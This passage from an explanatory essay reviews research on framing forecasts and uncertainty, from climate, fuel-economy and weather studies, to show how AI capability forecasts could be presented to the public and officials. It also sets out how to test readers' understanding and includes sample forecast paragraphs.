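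The focus groups are more informative about the step from concern to action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought they were responsible for retraining or protecting their own position. Someone who thinks this way can become much more worried without supporting any new policy, which would explain Menon and Zhang's results fairly well. Distrust could have the same effect. Americans have little trust in government oversight of AI, according to the Maxwell School, and a worried person who expects the government to fail has less reason to ask it for help.

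Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) start from a similar puzzle in a study of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. AI hasn't become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies, even though new technologies have often caused political conflict and many people expect AI to transform work. If concern easily led to political demands, AI would probably be more divisive by now.

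### Do real incidents bring AI closer?

An event may persuade people more than a forecast because they don't have to believe a prediction. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, then rose when the press reported on the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. Neither the 2023 statement on extinction nor the international summit at Bletchley Park had produced a comparable rise.

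This is suggestive but weak evidence about nearness. The stories were shocking and got heavy press coverage, which may be why people searched. Searching also isn't the same as supporting a law. And people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so reporting one terrible case can raise concern far beyond what the numbers justify.

Trippenbach and colleagues mention an exception to their own rule. The 1983 television film The Day After affected American opinion about nuclear war, an abstract danger on a scale nobody had experienced. They explain that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities. If they're right, a story can make an unprecedented danger feel real when it builds on something people have lived through. The software firm in the earlier scenario might work this way, since most office workers remember a day when a bad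 update stopped everything. But that memory would make them believe in a bad update, and not necessarily in a forecast of what AI will be able to do by 2030.

### What climate communicators have learned

Climate communicators have been trying to reduce psychological distance for much longer than AI communicators have. They have often recommended talking about local floods instead of polar bears, and the results have been mixed.

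In *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (2012), Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon analysed survey answers from 1,822 people in Britain and found that those who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it. But the correlation doesn't show which came first, since concerned people may look for signs of climate change around them. People who thought developing countries would suffer most were also more prepared to save energy, even though those countries are far away.

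Experiments with local messages have had mixed results. Scannell and Gifford reported in *Personally Relevant Climate Change* (2013) that residents of British Columbia who read about local effects were more engaged than people who had read nothing. In an earlier experiment by Spence and Pidgeon, British students thought the effects of climate change were more severe when the text described distant places, likely because the effects often are more severe elsewhere. A writer who describes a wetter British winter instead of a drowned island makes the danger nearer but also smaller. Brügger and colleagues concluded in a 2015 review that bringing climate change closer doesn't reliably increase people's willingness to act, and can make some of them defensive.

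In the largest test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) compared how 11 ways of encouraging climate action affected the beliefs, policy support and behavior of 59,440 people in 63 countries. One method, designed to reduce psychological distance, gave examples of recent disasters in the participant's own country. This method strengthened beliefs about climate change more than any other, but only by 2.3%. Support for climate policy rose most, by 2.6%, when people wrote a letter to a member of a future generation, which does little to make the problem feel closer. Participants could also do a tedious task that would pay for real trees. None of the 11 methods got people to do more of it, and several got them to do less.

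Communicators may also have been trying to reduce a psychological distance that most people do not feel. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute argued in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023) that most people already see climate change as happening now and close to home. Surveys by Yale University complicate this a little, because about 70% of Americans expect global warming to harm future generations but usually fewer than half expect it to harm them personally. Even so, a campaign that assumes everyone sees climate change as a future problem will tell most of its audience something they already know.

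The weak connection between feeling close to a risk and acting on it probably applies to AI too. Menon and Zhang place their results within this wider research, which finds that making people feel closer to a risk doesn't necessarily increase support for policies against it. The reasons also apply outside climate change. However close a problem seems, people may dislike the cost of a policy, doubt that it will work or think that someone else should pay.

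Using a message to make a topic feel near works differently for AI than for climate change. A flood in the next town has already happened, so readers don't have to believe a forecast. An AI that can do day-long software tasks four times in five may not exist yet, so readers have to trust the forecasters first. AI also probably feels more distant than climate change to many people, as the Swedish answers suggest, which leaves more room for a message to make it feel closer.

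### How near a forecast should feel

Climate scientists are confident that warming has begun, so a message that makes it feel present is accurate. Making future AI feel as near as possible, however, would often be misleading. The public's median date for the eight-hour forecast was seven years later than the experts', so a message that made a typical reader's estimate a few years earlier would move it closer to expert opinion. A similar message about general AI could easily make the reader expect it this decade, which the experts consider unlikely.

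A writer can use a concrete example without making the forecast date sound closer than it is. For the official deciding on a retraining course, the example might be a junior programmer who spends Monday fixing a well-described bug. The writer would then give the eight-hour forecast with its odds and name the survey, since an anonymous prediction is easier to dismiss. The writer should also say what the official could decide differently, such as whether to fund one year of the course before committing to a second. Otherwise, an official who believes the date and worries about the programmer may still conclude that retraining is the programmer's responsibility.

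## Testing whether readers understand more and decide better

An official who reads the eight-hour forecast might like how it's written, remember the year 2030, understand the odds, and still decide poorly about the retraining course. Researchers have to test these outcomes separately, because a new format can improve one and leave the others unchanged. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, a review of ways to present medical results, sorts its studies by whether they measured perception, memory, decisions and intentions, or actual behaviour.

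### One question for each outcome

| Outcome | Question for someone who has read the eight-hour forecast | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Which of these two versions would you rather read in a newspaper? | Share choosing each |
| Recall | (Next day, without the text) By what year did the median expert give AI an even chance of reaching this level? | Correct if 2030 |
| Understanding | Suppose AI reaches the level in the forecast. If a firm gives it 100 of these tasks, how many should the firm expect it to fail? | Correct if about 20 |
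| Decision | A retraining course costs a city $7 million. It will save $10 million if AI reaches this level by 2030, and nothing otherwise. Going by the median expert, should the city expect the course to save more than it costs? | Correct if "no" |

The answer to the understanding question is 20, a number that doesn't appear in the forecast, so readers can't get it right from memory alone. Readers who confuse the two percentages will probably answer 50. Asking for the chance of success by 2030 would be a worse test, because people who have no idea often say "fifty-fifty" and would be right by accident.

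The correct answer to the decision question is not to fund the course, because the expected saving is 0.5 × $10 million, or $5 million, which is less than the course costs. A reader who mistook the 80% for the odds would expect to save $8 million and would fund it. If the course cost $3 million, readers would fund it whether or not they made this mistake, so their answers wouldn't reveal it. These sums are invented, and a real city might pay for the course anyway to protect people who can't afford to retrain. The question tests whether readers can use the forecast, so a good score doesn't mean they would choose a good policy.

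Readers' preference is the easiest outcome to measure and the least informative. *Effect of different visual presentations on the public's comprehension of prognostic information* reports two randomised trials of ways to show a patient's outlook. In one, 33% of people liked a bar graph best, 30% preferred plain text and 14% chose a diagram made of small symbols. People also tended to favour whichever format they had just used. An editor who has spent a week on one draft is likely to prefer it for the same reason. In the other trial, none of the three graphics helped people understand the information significantly better than text did.

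### Gallons per 100 miles

Some of the clearest evidence that the format of information can change people's choices comes from research on cars. In 2008, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll showed that Americans misjudge fuel savings because they compare cars in miles per gallon. The fuel a car needs for a given distance is the distance divided by its miles per gallon, so each extra mile per gallon saves less fuel than the one before.

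In one experiment, 171 people chose between two plans to cut an imaginary town's fuel use. The town owned 100 cars that got 15 miles per gallon and 100 that got 34, and each car drove 10,000 miles a year. The first plan replaced the 15-mpg cars with ones that got 19, and the second replaced the 34-mpg cars with ones that got 44. The first plan saves 14,035 gallons a year and the second saves 6,684, even though the second raises miles per gallon by more. Only 25% of people who saw just miles per gallon chose the first plan, compared with 64% of those who also saw gallons per 100 miles.

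This only changed the unit, and it probably worked because the goal was to save gallons and the new unit let people compare gallons directly. A manager who has to hire people to correct an AI's mistakes could likewise find "20 failures in every 100 tasks" more useful than "80% success".

But the choice was hypothetical, and more than a third of people still got it wrong. Gamliel and Peer (2015), in *Consumers’ Overestimation of Average Fuel-Efficiency*, studied a related mistake in which people take the simple average of a car's city and motorway figures. They found that consumption figures didn't fully eliminate the mistake. According to Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency*, official US fuel labels now include gallons per mile, although less prominently than miles per gallon.

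Real purchases are harder to change. E2e's *Current Projects* describes a field experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel testing whether the illusion misleads actual car buyers. In 2019 they reported that giving buyers information about fuel costs had no detectable effect on the average fuel economy of the cars they bought. This doesn't contradict Larrick and Soll, because the buyers were given costs rather than gallons per 100 miles. But people also choose a car for its price, size and looks, while the imaginary town had only one goal.

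### Salting roads in Washington state

Susan Joslyn's laboratory at the University of Washington has tested whether stating uncertainty in numbers improves decisions about the weather. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes an experiment in which 304 students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 winter days. Each day they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads, or pay nothing and risk a $6,000 fine if the temperature fell to freezing. The best strategy is to salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. Students could win real money by making good decisions.

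Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group saw nothing else. The others also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, the same chance as a number of days out of 100, or a computer's advice on whether to salt. The table shows how much worse their choices were than the best strategy, and how much they trusted the forecasts on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Forecast | Average daily loss against the best strategy | Trust |
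|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| With advice | $293 | 2.2 |
| With a percentage | $223 | 2.6 |
| With days out of 100 | $205 | 2.8 |

Numbers cut the loss by about a third. The advice made no reliable difference, even though following it every day would have matched the best strategy. Students often overrode the computer's advice, perhaps because nobody had told them what rule it was using. A minister may also override a recommendation that comes without the odds behind it.

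The students made better choices without working out the best strategy. Only two of the 155 who had seen numbers said they had weighed the cost of salt against the fine. Those who described a cut-off usually salted once the chance of freezing reached around 27% to 31%, which was too high. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who had seen numbers salted less often than those who hadn't. This could matter for forecasts of AI disasters, where precautions may be worthwhile at much lower probabilities.

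The figures in the table come from the half of the students who started with the more accurate forecasts. For the other half, the format made no significant difference. Numbers may therefore help little with readers who have already seen several AI forecasts fail. The students also found out 120 times, each time the next morning, whether they had been right, while an official who acts on a forecast for 2030 makes one decision and waits years for the result.

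Other weather experiments mostly had similar results. In *Communication of uncertainty in weather forecasts*, Marimo, Kaplan and colleagues (2012) paid University of Exeter students for correct choices about temperatures up to five days ahead. Students who saw the uncertainty in the forecast did better on average. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds (2016) examined whether numbers might confuse some people. People who were good with numbers did better in her three studies, but no group did much worse when the forecast included them. *Decisions With Uncertainty*, a summary of this research, concludes that the benefit depends critically on expressing the uncertainty in a way that suits the decision.

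### Numbers and national security officials

Politicians and officials might react differently from students, and some intelligence agencies fear that numbers would make these decision-makers overconfident. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 officials, mostly US military officers at about the rank of colonel, and on 3,017 people recruited online. In the first of two experiments, people read about a proposed action, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. Some saw the risks described in words such as "likely", and others in percentages such as 65%. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

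Numbers didn't increase support for action in any group. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage scenario, average support for the raid was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. Among online participants, support for action was 0.45 points lower with numbers across all the scenarios. In the main group of 208 officials, it was only 0.1 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

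Readers given percentages may have been cautious because they could multiply them. In the hostage scenario, there was a 65% chance that the hostages were in the building and an 80% chance of getting them out alive if they were, so the overall chance of success was 52%. "Likely" and "very likely" sound much more promising together. Friedman and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they say people may instead be biased against acting on numbers. The scenarios also had no correct answer, so the experiment can't tell us whether the format improved decisions, only that it can change them.

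### What is known about AI forecasts

There seems to be no published experiment in which presenting an AI forecast differently changed what people did about their training, career or spending, or what officials did about policy. The experiments on attitudes, such as Menon and Zhang's, which used three different dates, measured worry and support for policies.

The closest evidence measures what people intend to do. Philipp Lergetporer and colleagues told German workers how much of their occupation machines could do. People in highly automatable jobs became about five percentage points more likely to say they were willing to take further training. But the information was about the workers' own occupation and included no forecast date or probability, and they could say yes to training in the survey without committing to it.

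In *Anticipating AI*, Fossett (2026) lists a registered randomised trial that may help. Fossett and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Harvard Business School and Northwestern are studying beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning. The intervention began in July 2025 and was due to end on 30 September 2026. The public entry, dated February 2026, has no results, and it omits the sample size, the outcomes and what each group sees so that participants can't find out. How much communicators can learn from the trial will depend on whether it measures enrolment in a course or only plans to enrol, which the title leaves unclear.

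### Running a test

A newsroom or a government department can test a comparison without a research grant. The writer drafts two versions that differ in one respect, such as "80% success" and "20 failures in every 100 tasks", and writes down the questions and correct answers before anyone reads either version. If the versions also differ in length or tone, nobody will know which change affected readers' answers.

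Next, the writer interviews five to ten people who resemble the intended readers. Each reads one version, puts it away and explains it in their own words. If somebody says, "So half of all programmers will be out of work by 2030," the writer has found a misunderstanding that a multiple-choice question might have missed. The writer then fixes the draft and tests it on new people. So few interviews can't show which version is better, but they are an easy way to find out what readers get wrong.

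A randomised test is worth running only after trying out the comparison on users. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* is a good model. The researchers first tried out their graph on users, then randomly gave 407 people one of two formats and tested their understanding. They showed people both formats side by side only at the end, when they asked which one they preferred. Neither format led to significantly better understanding.

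The number of readers needed depends on the size of the improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

readers. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a rise from 50% to 60%, this is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 people per version and 770 in all.

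| Correct answers | People per version |
|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | About 90 |
| 50% to 60% | About 385 |
| 50% to 55% | About 1,560 |
| 50% to 52.5% | About 6,300 |

Detecting a change in decisions usually takes a larger sample than detecting a change in understanding. If a clearer version helps an extra 10% of readers understand the forecast, and a quarter of those then choose differently, the decision changes for only 2.5% of readers. A test with 385 people per version would probably miss that. Even when a test of that size detects an effect, the estimate is imprecise. A measured rise of 10 percentage points would have a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17 points.

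The choice of participants matters as much as their number. *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?* recruited 858 people through social media and hospital adverts, and 70% of them answered all four numeracy questions correctly. They found every format understandable, but a less numerate group might not have. The bar graph study avoided this problem by recruiting equal numbers of people with high and low numeracy scores.

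### When the reader is a minister

A randomised test needs many participants, and a country has only one minister for employment. Even with 20 officials per version, a test would reliably detect only a very large improvement, such as a rise from 50% to nearly 90% correct. Larger studies of officials are possible when an institution helps. Friedman and colleagues got response rates above 95% because military colleges gave the surveys to whole groups of students. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments of uncertainty. A civil service college could test two versions of an AI briefing on its students in the same way.

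For AI, most of the evidence on officials comes from surveys. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. About half (52%) said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they did. Because 76% supported retraining, a test that measured only support for it would have little room to show improvement. Asking officials to choose between retraining and something else they want would be more informative.

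In a single briefing, the adviser can still check whether the minister has understood by asking her to explain the forecast as she would to a colleague. The adviser can then ask whether she would decide differently if the chance were 20% or 80%. If she wouldn't, the forecast isn't affecting her decision, and a better comparison won't change that. A few weeks later, the adviser can check whether "a 50% chance by 2030" has become "by 2030" in the written decision.

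Asking her for a probability of her own is riskier. In Friedman and colleagues' second experiment, officials estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Those who answered in numbers made errors 14% larger on average than those who chose from seven phrases, because they were more often too certain. The least accurate officials accounted for most of the difference. The adviser should also ask her separately how solid she thinks the evidence is, since Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, warn that analysts and decision makers often struggle to say what "confidence" means.

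### The eight-hour forecast, finished

Nobody has tested the two paragraphs below, so they are drafts for the procedure above. A newspaper could print this one:

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts when AI would be able to do programming tasks that take a skilled person a full working day or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030, so it could easily happen earlier or later than that. Forecasters with unusually good records gave the same chance by 2028, and members of the public by 2037. AI at that level would still fail about one task in five. The forecast covers only tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and most jobs involve a lot of other work.

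| Sentence beginning | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| "In spring 2026" | Who made the forecast and when; the length and kind of task |
| "The expert in the middle" | The 50% probability and the date |
| "Even then" | The 80% success rate |
| "The forecast covers only" | The limits of the test |
| "Forecasters with" | The disagreement between groups |

The minister's version keeps the exact figures and adds what she could do. It leaves out the public's date, which wouldn't help her decide:

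In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed four times in five on self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, as measured by METR's benchmark. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028, and extending the rates of progress measured up to May 2026 gives a date between about September 2026 and January 2027. These dates all depend on one set of tests, and one new model can move the trend by months. They don't show how many junior programmers employers will want, which also depends on what AI costs and how fast firms adopt it. The department could fund the first year of the retraining course now and decide on the second after checking METR's latest results and how many junior programmers firms are hiring.

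| Sentence beginning | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| "In a spring 2026 survey" | All six parts: capability, test, date, probability, conditions and forecaster |
| "The median superforecaster" | The disagreement between forecasters, and between forecasts and the trend |
| "All these dates" | How easily new evidence could change the estimates |
| "They don't show" | The limit of the forecast to what AI can do |
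| "The department could" | Nothing from the forecast; this is the adviser's recommendation |
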